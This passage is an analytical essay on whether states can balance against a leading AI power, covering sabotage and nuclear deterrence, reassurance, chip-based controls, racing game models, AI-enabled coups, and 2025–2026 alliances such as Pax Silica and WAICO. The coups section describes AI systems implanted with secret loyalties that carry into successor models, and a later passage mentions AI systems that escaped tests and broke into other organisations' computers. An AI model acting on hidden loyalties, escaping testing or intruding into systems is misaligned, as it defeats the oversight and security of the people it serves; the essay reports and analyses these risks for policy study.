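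Deterrence also requires data centres to remain vulnerable. The superpowers accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect fortification to fail, but they want states to agree not to try it, because even a rumour of it could cause alarm.

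Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, questioned the paper's argument in a 2025 commentary. One weakness of the nuclear comparison is that a government could reasonably think an AI project worth the risk of sabotage. The project would grow over months, look much like ordinary business, and might lose only time and equipment if sabotaged, whereas a nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable act and the country that ordered it could expect destruction in return. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded in the title of their reply that mutual sabotage "probably won't work".

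Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" (quoted in Patell and Guest 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, an unreliable threat of sabotage may be better than relying on the leader's goodwill. That is a reason to want deterrence, but it does not show that deterrence would work.

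Rivals might also hesitate to carry out the threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that the two countries furthest ahead in AI both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

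Successful sabotage may only delay the leader. If a rival six months behind delays the leader by six months, the two are level, and each can then sabotage the other. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want this standoff to last for decades, and they expect it to push states towards inspections and agreements. Meanwhile, the leader's AI might learn to defend networks well enough to keep saboteurs out, so rivals that wait for proof of danger could lose their best means of responding to it.

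### Nuclear weapons as a check on the leader

A nuclear-armed rival does not need to match the leader's AI if it can still destroy the leader's cities. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish two degrees of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a leader could overpower others through cyberattacks or advanced drones, for example, but would still fear nuclear retaliation. With a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation.

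To get a strategic monopoly, a leader might use AI to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or to build defences that stopped whatever survived its attack. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one. On average two would still get through, and the chance of stopping them all would be only 13%. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, the leader would need about a 99.97% chance of stopping each one. This assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. A leader would do better to look for a weakness the warheads share, such as the network that carries the launch order.

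Patell and Guest cite several writers, including the analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who think a leader could ignore retaliation only if many demanding technical conditions were met. James Fearon, whose work on bargaining helps to explain preventive war, has argued that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

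Rendall and colleagues are less confident, because people may be no better at predicting a superintelligence's methods than gorillas are at predicting ours. That is a fair reason to avoid certainty, but not to expect any particular defence to fail. The case for nuclear deterrence is strongest soon after a leader pulls ahead, while the leader still has to build and test what its AI has designed. The case weakens if the leader keeps a large lead for many years.

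A working deterrent would still protect only some of the leader's rivals. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and an ally's promise to use its own on their behalf may not be credible. Nuclear threats also work poorly against harm that is gradual or hard to trace. A government would be unlikely to launch missiles because foreign AI had bankrupted its industries, and if its power grid failed, it might not know whom to blame. The leader could then dominate most of the world while a few nuclear powers kept their independence, which would fall short of a singleton.

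Fear of losing a deterrent is dangerous even when mistaken. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments that doubt their weapons would survive may become quicker to use them in a crisis. Weaker states might also let computers decide when to launch. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which partly automated the order to retaliate.

### How a leader might reassure its rivals

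Rivals have less reason to attack a leader they believe will leave them alone. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. A leader's good behaviour now is weak evidence of how it would act once dominant, because nothing would bind it then. This is known as the commitment problem.

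Many gestures meant to reassure a rival fail, however large the sacrifice, because an aggressive leader would sacrifice even more than a restrained one to prevent a war. Suppose dominating its rival would be worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 3 if the rival launched a preventive war. A restrained leader would give up as much as 3 to prevent the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 13, because preventing the war would also preserve its chance of dominating the rival later.

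A promise is more useful if the leader faces a penalty only for breaking it. In this example, a penalty of more than 10 would make even an aggressive leader keep its word. But it is hard to find a penalty that large that would still matter to a country with overwhelming power.

| Kind of assurance | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | A pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Only if a broken promise costs more than domination is worth. Voters might not object, and other countries might be unable to punish it |
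| Money spent whatever happens later | Research on making AI follow its rules | No, because an aggressive leader would pay more than a restrained one |
| Property the leader can lose | AI chips in a foreign country, which the leader uses remotely and the host can seize | Possibly, if the stake is large enough and the leader cannot take it back by force |
| Removal of the means to attack | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | Yes, if they work, make up most of its arsenal, and rivals can check them |

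Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. This would be a weak guarantee, since training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour and people with a model's files can cheaply undo much of it. Rivals would have to check the models they knew about and rule out secret ones. Even a model that refused to help with conquest might invent something that other systems could use for conquest, or help build a successor that would help.

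Weapons that can only defend have a similar problem. They must reliably detect whether an attack has taken place, and either side might try to fool them. It is easier to make a weapon switch itself off outside a permitted area, because it only has to detect its own location.

Changes in the law are more practical but weaker. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes. Such laws would need careful wording. Patell and Guest point out that one earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a quick attack by machines.

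Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war if rivals are unsure how much danger they are in. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the leader will get one if it is possible, and a 40% chance that the leader would then use it to destroy the rival's independence, for a combined risk of 10%. If the rival counts losing its independence as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 8, it prefers war, because its expected loss from waiting is 10. If reassurance lowers the 40% to 20%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 5, and the rival prefers to wait.

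Reassurance works best on rivals that already doubt that the leader is dangerous. If it prevents a needless war, everyone benefits. But a gesture that calms a rival without limiting what the leader can do also removes one of the conditions for balancing, which is that the rival feels threatened.

### Guarantees in the chips

Controls built into AI chips could make some promises easier to check. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several, mainly as a way of keeping chips from terrorists and smugglers. A chip could work out which country it was in from the time signals take to reach it from known places. It could be designed not to work in a large cluster, or to stop working unless it regularly received a coded authorisation. Between states, the same methods might enforce a limit on the size of training runs. If chips needed authorisation from two governments, either could halt a project without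 attacking it.

Patell and Guest discuss a more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which the hardware itself would enforce agreed rules about what an AI system could do. Its supporters have suggested using it to preserve a balance of power between countries even when one would otherwise pull far ahead. In 2025 they estimated that the technology might need several years of development.

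Older chips without such controls would matter less over time. If the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, chips in use today will make up about 6% of the total in three years. But a state could secretly make new chips without the controls, or use its AI to find a way round them. A leader would also have to accept the arrangement while its rivals could still punish it for refusing.

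### Two models of racing and restraint

A leader that fears its own AI may slow down without rivals forcing it to. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C if there is a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage over the loser, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winning state raced, a figure based on surveys of experts, and zero if it paused.

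When both make the same choice, the state in front wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 on the same scale as Δ. The table applies the paper's formulas with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The lead of 0.2 is an illustration, and gives the state in front an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

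| State | Pauses if its rival pauses, when C is at least | Pauses even if its rival races, when C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| State with a lead of 0.2 | Any cost | 1.4 |
| State that is 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppose both states think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good (C = 2). Two equal states would each pause if they trusted the other to do so. But if one has a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The laggard's racing is a form of internal balancing, and it exposes both states to the catastrophe the leader was trying to avoid.

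States can agree to pause more easily when the prize, W, is smaller. If the states are equal, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the minimum cost at which they can agree to pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ has almost the same effect, because it makes the contest less predictable and so gives each state less to gain by racing.

Roussel and colleagues present their result as support for a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper is unreviewed, and two of its writers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. A more serious problem is that one state always wins in the model, even when both pause. Pausing makes the eventual winner's AI safe but does not stop the winner from dominating the loser. With W at 1, a mutual pause could end in a singleton.

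In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study an ongoing contest in which two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow at a rate of α for each unit of capability it adds and shrink at a smaller rate, β, for each unit its rival adds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

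If the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the companies cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and a safe pace are possible equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, a safe pace remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not.

The thresholds come from comparing the danger with the extra growth from racing. If both companies race, their profits grow faster than at a safe pace by the first amount, which justifies only a smaller risk. If a company's rival will race regardless, slowing down alone means giving up the second amount of growth, so slowing down is worthwhile only when the risk is larger.

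For example, suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10% a year and g is one-half. The companies race if the risk is below 5% a year, and may either race or slow down if it is between 5% and 10%. Above 10%, a company would sometimes slow down even against a rival that always raced. If safety research moved at 80% of the maximum speed, the thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%.

A leader following the pacing strategy may let its rival catch up. It waits for safety research to advance while the follower develops at full speed, and once they are level, both continue at a safe pace. Fear of disaster then restores the balance without any alliance. But if the leader starts too far ahead of safety research, it keeps racing, because waiting sacrifices too much growth and still exposes it to danger.

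Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case where each company can hide its progress until it deploys a model after a fixed delay, so a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example above, with a discount rate of 15% and a risk of 5.5% a year, restraint survives only if the delay is about a year or less. At a risk of 7% a year, it survives a delay of up to 4.7 years. This version assumes that a model creates no danger until its developer deploys it, which is too optimistic if the developer is already using the model to build a successor.

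The model also assumes that a company that falls behind earns less, but that its rival can't eliminate it or take over its business. If a large enough lead could end the contest for good, companies would be more tempted to race than these thresholds imply.

### Why racing may defeat itself

People who favour racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) before rejecting it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) If neither side races, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both get more if neither races than if both do.

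Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this leaves out much of the danger. Suppose any race adds risks that lower each side's payoff by 2. Racing alone then brings 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If both race, each gets 0, and a side that holds back while the other races gets −2. Racing now makes sense only for a side that expects the other to race. A government's own behaviour affects what the other side expects, so announcing a race may lead the other side to race as the government feared.

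In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs that make an AI race seem necessary also make it more dangerous for the country that runs it. The more decisive the winner's advantage appears, the more reason other countries have to start a war to stop anyone from gaining it. Hurrying also raises the risk that the winner will lose control of its AI.

Rendall and colleagues added that a race has at most one winner, which might not be the country that started it. They also thought that China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke a race that the United States might otherwise have avoided.

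The case for racing depends partly on whether balancing works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing would be much less frightening if the winner did not gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the other countries, "at least jointly", could resist the winner and might catch up. A government would have little reason to take large risks to come first if it was confident that a coalition could restrain any leader. If it expected the coalition to fail, it would have a stronger motive to race, but also more to fear from a rival's attempt to stop it.

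### A leader inside its own country

A company with the best AI has no army to stop its own government from shutting it down. But if the government comes to rely on the company's AI to run its networks and weapons, shutting the company down would weaken the government's own defences.

Foreign rivals may not see much difference between an AI company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power. Rivals could therefore balance against the United States because of a company it did not fully control.

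A greater danger to the state may come from people who already hold high office in it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. A person seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, police and officials. They can check a ruler by refusing, much as a coalition of states can check a leading state. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed robots and AI administrators that obeyed one person would remove the need for such cooperation.

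Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state might replace human staff with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty, which could pass to later models if the first ones helped to build them. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan the coup, without having to recruit people who could betray it.

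Proposed safeguards against AI-assisted coups include training AI systems to refuse to help with them, checking the systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable models. With that access, a legislature or court could oppose a president who broke the law using AI about as capable as the president's. But wider access would also give foreign spies more people to approach, so a government worried about losing its lead to other countries would have a reason, or an excuse, to let very few people use its best AI.

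## What states and companies have done, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 most governments responded to the American lead in AI by trying to share in its benefits. China resisted, mainly by building up its own industry, and many smaller countries kept on good terms with both China and the United States. No group of countries united to stop the leader, although the balancing objection predicts that they would.

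This is weak evidence against the objection, because no actor had a decisive lead. Rivals were months behind and might still catch up. Two years is also a short time to judge them by, since the coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France took more than twenty years to win.

Motives are hard to separate too. A government that joins an American supply-chain group probably wants a mix of protection from China, more chips and a better trade deal. The table therefore classifies the main acts of states by the effect they would have if they worked, which is easier to judge than motive.

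| Act | Date | Type | Directed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea, Australia and India join Pax Silica, an American-led group that protects AI supply chains | From December 2025 | External balancing, by siding with the AI leader | China |
| The United Arab Emirates and Qatar join the same group | 2026 | Bandwagoning | Nobody in particular |
| China develops its own chips and models | Throughout | Internal balancing | United States |
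| China founds the World AI Cooperation Organisation | July 2026 | Soft balancing | United States |
| Kazakhstan joins both groups | June and July 2026 | Hedging | Dependence on either power |
| Middle-ranking countries discuss pooling their AI resources | From January 2026 | External balancing, mostly still proposed | United States and China |
| Norway and Finland lead a call for control of advanced AI | September 2026 | None of these | No country |
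| The United States and China agree to hold talks on AI | September 2026 | None of these | No country |

### Pax Silica and the countries that side with the leader

The American government announced Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect the supply of AI by securing the silicon and other minerals that chipmakers need, according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists the first signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

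On 15 November 2026 these seven, with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), signed the San Francisco Declaration. The text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes the technology and infrastructure that the ten governments think need protecting. The technology includes software, materials and know-how that could give hostile actors a military advantage or economic leverage, and the infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and data networks. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, with proposed subjects such as AI adoption and supply-chain security. But the declaration does not name China or require anyone to ban a particular export, so a government could sign it without changing its policies.

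Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

Several members use Pax Silica to balance against China. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020, and Japan has a territorial dispute with China. India and Japan have joined the strongest AI power to resist a weaker one that is closer to them. This fits Walt's theory and Levy and Thompson's finding that great powers tend to ally with the leading sea power. Frightened countries do look for allies, as the balancing objection says, but in this case their alliance strengthens the AI leader.

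The UAE has less reason to fear China and more to gain from American technology. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) mentions a joint working group on AI that first met in April 2026 and a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the US and the UAE announced during Trump's 2025 visit. This looks like what Schweller called bandwagoning for profit. If the friendship ended, the UAE could keep part of its reward for a while, since the data centres will be on its soil, but they would still need new American chips every few years.

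In June 2026, the United States gave countries that rely on its AI a reason to worry. Anthropic had offered Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited version. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, but later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as a reminder of how much other countries' access depends on decisions in Washington.

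Five months later, nine governments signed the San Francisco Declaration alongside the United States. Some followers might have pulled away instead if they judged the leader by its behaviour. The restrictions may have ended too soon to change anyone's policy. They may also have made some governments more careful to stay on good terms with the United States, because a country with no advanced model of its own has a lot to lose by quarrelling with its supplier. If the second explanation is right, threats from an AI leader could bring its followers closer, at least while they still hoped to keep their access.

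### China's response

China has relied mainly on its own strength, as Waltz's theory expects of the second-strongest state. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced technology in 2019, when it blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei, and in 2022 it limited China's purchases of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. In July 2026 Huawei showed a system that links many of its own chips to make up for their individual weakness. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) also cites a report by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, that the company had effectively lost the Chinese data-centre market and that its absence had helped competitors build up their own customers and developers.

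The American restrictions have held back Chinese AI, but they have also given Chinese chipmakers a market without their strongest competitor. A leader that denies its rivals a technology gains time but also encourages them to balance internally. Whether denial helps the leader overall depends on how much it can do with that time.

China can also hurt the leader directly. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics, then suspended the ban until late November 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the United States tightened its chip controls again. This is a more forceful kind of soft balancing than the votes against the Iraq war, because American factories need the minerals.

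The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is China's attempt to balance through an institution. The Chinese government proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Serbia, Belarus and ten African states. None of the founders belongs to the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

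WAICO has since grown to 38 signatories, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing quoted in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Some WAICO members do have a quarrel with the United States. Iran, which signed in August, is balancing against an enemy by joining a Chinese-led body. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian diplomat attacked "unilateral coercive measures" and accused the United States and Israel of using AI in their war against his country (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

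Most of the others probably joined for what China offers. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries. China has also given grants or loans for projects that use AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to research that Business Standard cites. A government that signs up for training and loans is bandwagoning with the second-strongest power. This still helps China balance, because each new member is a possible customer for its models and a vote for its preferred rules.

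WAICO helps less with the contest over the technology itself. China is the only founding member with AI near the frontier, so the other members add almost nothing to its computing power or research ability. China could be what Layne called a coalition magnet, strong enough to attract and protect the others, but the agreement provides for joint research, training and standards. The other members would have little to contribute if the contest depended on who had the best model.

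China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States, the AI leader, to join Waico, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. This differs from the coalitions against Napoleon, which Britain did not invite him to join. China made the same offer to the European Commission, which had already joined Pax Silica on behalf of the whole European Union (Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*). The invitation to the United States may be sincere, or it may be a way to make Pax Silica look exclusive at little risk, since China had little reason to expect the American government to accept.

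### Countries that join both sides

Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and three weeks later was in Shanghai for the WAICO signing. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that "everyone is hedging". According to the paper, Kazakhstan's government has an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data centre valley", and Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025. Kazakhstan can offer minerals and cheap electricity, which both the United States and China want.

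Several countries are dealing with both sides without joining both groups. Indonesia belongs to WAICO, but Mari Pangestu of its National Economic Council said the country should be able to belong to both and choose the best system. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, was considering WAICO. The Saudi AI company Humain built a platform on a Chinese open model, and Saudi Arabia also had a deal for Nvidia's chips. A Japanese professor told Business Standard that even Japan, which depends on the United States for its defence, will probably use cheaper Chinese models for tasks where security matters less.

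Hedging makes it harder for a leader to dominate these countries, because each can turn to another partner. But it also makes them unavailable to a coalition against the leader. If Kazakhstan joined an effort to stop American AI, it would lose what it had gained from the United States.

The American government has tried to make countries choose between its AI initiatives and China's. The State Department warned that nobody can be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision of AI. Under that wording, a country could still sign a Chinese agreement if it then did little about it. Kazakhstan was not among the ten signatories in San Francisco, but neither was the European Union, so its absence may mean nothing.

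Suppose a country values access to American AI at 6, access to Chinese AI at 4, and access to both at 8 because they partly overlap. It joins both groups if it can. If the American government forces it to choose, it picks the American group, and China has to improve its offer by more than 2 to win it over. If the American lead widens until American access is worth 12, China has to more than triple its offer. A leader far enough ahead could therefore turn most hedgers into followers by making them choose. While the lead is small, the same demand could drive some members away, since China would need to improve its offer only a little.

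### Whether the middle powers can pool enough to matter

The middle powers are countries with large economies or capable armed forces that are still much weaker than the United States and China. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at the World Economic Forum in Davos that these countries should work together, "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". The political scientist Ian Bremmer quotes him in Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers*. Carney's proposal comes closer than any other idea governments have discussed to the coalition that the balancing objection describes, although it would oppose two leaders instead of one.

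*Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, applied Carney's idea to AI. The club would include the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Its members would do research together, particularly on approaches that American and Chinese companies have neglected, such as AI that understands the physical world. They would share their computing centres. The European Union planned to spend €20 billion on centres with up to 100,000 advanced chips, and could trade time on them for time on British or Canadian machines. The club would also offer its AI to poorer countries, giving them a third supplier to bargain with.

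ECFR rejects the alternative, a special relationship with one of the leaders, as too risky. It cites Britain, from which the United States demanded concessions on trade and regulation despite their long friendship. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the more modest case that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice about the technology they use.

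Gideon Rachman is sceptical, arguing in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on the great powers and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will deepen that dependence. Bremmer gives more detailed reasons for doubt. The middle powers have no AI companies at the frontier, little to bargain with and no common strategy. Building a shared set of AI systems would be slow, and expensive when money is short. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America may also suspect that Western members want them to follow rules they had no part in making. The United States and China can also undermine whatever the others try to build.

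The figures support the sceptics if the club aims to match the leaders. Segal estimates that the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing power and China had 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. If all the other countries joined the club and lost a fifth of their computing power through working together, they could use 8%, about half of China's share and a ninth of the United States' share. ECFR hopes that a new approach to AI would need less computing power, but the leaders could copy it and run it on many more chips.

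A coalition may not need to match the leader if it controls something the leader needs. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues for small groups of countries that use such bottlenecks together. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and no other company can yet replace them. Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of China's silicon, although China produces more raw silicon than anyone else. A country's share of computing power doesn't measure this kind of strength, because a country with 1% of the world's chips could delay everyone else's production if it were the only source of one essential part.

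But countries often find substitutes when someone cuts off their supply. Liu recalls that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers. A cutoff could also take years to affect an AI leader, because if ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they had. And middle powers have so far used their best-known bottleneck to help the leader, because the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China at American urging.

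Winter-Levy and colleagues offer a way to tell when each side is right. They set out four scenarios based on how fast the best AI improves and how much better it is than open-source or other cheap alternatives, a gap they call the frontier premium. "Chokepoint World" combines fast progress with a large premium. "Tiered Access" presumably combines slow progress with a large premium, "Transform or Die" fast progress with a small one, and "Adopt for Advantage" slow progress with a small one. The table applies the two variables to the argument about a club.

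| | Cheap alternatives are nearly as good as the best AI | The best AI is far better than any alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Countries can use open models, so a club is possible but they have little need of one | A club has good reason to build its own models and enough time to do it |
| Fast progress | Every country can get strong AI, and what matters is how quickly it puts it to use | A joint model would arrive too late, so members need something the leader cannot do without |

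ECFR's plan best suits a world where AI progress is slow and the premium is large. Rachman's pessimism fits Chokepoint World, where one company or a small group has AI that nobody else can copy. The leading country then has the means and the motive to keep that AI from others. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the beginnings of this in the June 2026 restrictions.

For most of 2026 the world was closer to the left-hand column, because the best open models were only months behind the frontier. In that situation, the middle powers feel the least need for a club while they still have time to build one. If the premium grows quickly, they'll want one badly but it will be too late. Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore recommend acquiring bottlenecks early, since these are useful in nearly every scenario and most useful in the worst one. They cite Taiwan as an example to follow, because it invested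 in chipmaking in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew how much it would matter for AI.

Governments have made small moves so far. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a joint programme to fund attempts at AI breakthroughs. On 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, military AI and the testing of advanced models (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Three days later Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. British ministers evidently saw no conflict between the two agreements, and there may be none while cooperation with Norway stays this limited. Signing both suggests that Britain sees its middle-power partners as a supplement to American protection, not yet as a replacement for it.

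### Calls for control and the US–China dialogue

Governments also issued joint statements in 2026 that aimed to make AI safer and did not oppose any particular country. Norway and Finland launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. They asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI crossed certain thresholds.

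The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call. The signatories would probably have wanted the same rules if the most dangerous models had come from Finland, because they were reacting to AI systems that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. The call was therefore probably not soft balancing by the middle powers against the leaders, even though its rules would mostly restrict American and Chinese companies. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also wanted the United States and China to join, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He and his Norwegian partner decided not to ask for a slowdown.

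The call has no legal force, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes it as "just a call to action". It may matter more as practice at cooperating. The signatories included Kazakhstan, Singapore and the UAE, which had sided with the United States by joining Pax Silica, and other countries that had kept their distance. Governments that learn to share incident reports and test results would also have better information about a leader if they later needed to oppose one.

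Leading AI companies joined a similar declaration in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands among the signatories, together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. They committed to a common framework for testing advanced models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard form. Since leading companies signed the declaration themselves, it is probably not a coalition against them.

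In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for AI development to slow down (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Their calls covered everyone, whereas a laggard trying to restrain a leader would ask only the leader to slow down while it caught up.

A general slowdown could still help preserve a balance. If everyone's capabilities grew 8-fold a year instead of 1,000-fold, a follower that stayed four months behind would face a leader twice as capable as itself rather than 10 times as capable, even if nobody had tried to weaken the leader. But the lag might grow, because followers would have fewer new releases to copy.

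Talks between the United States and China are a different kind of restraint, because they involve only the leader and its main rival. In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to compare how they test models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

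The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told an American television interviewer afterwards that both wanted at least minimal safeguards but "didn't get into definitions", according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Bessent also confirmed that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

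A warning channel could prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding, such as one side mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other. It would not stop either side from pulling ahead. China is therefore balancing against the United States while negotiating with it, much as the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while building missiles.

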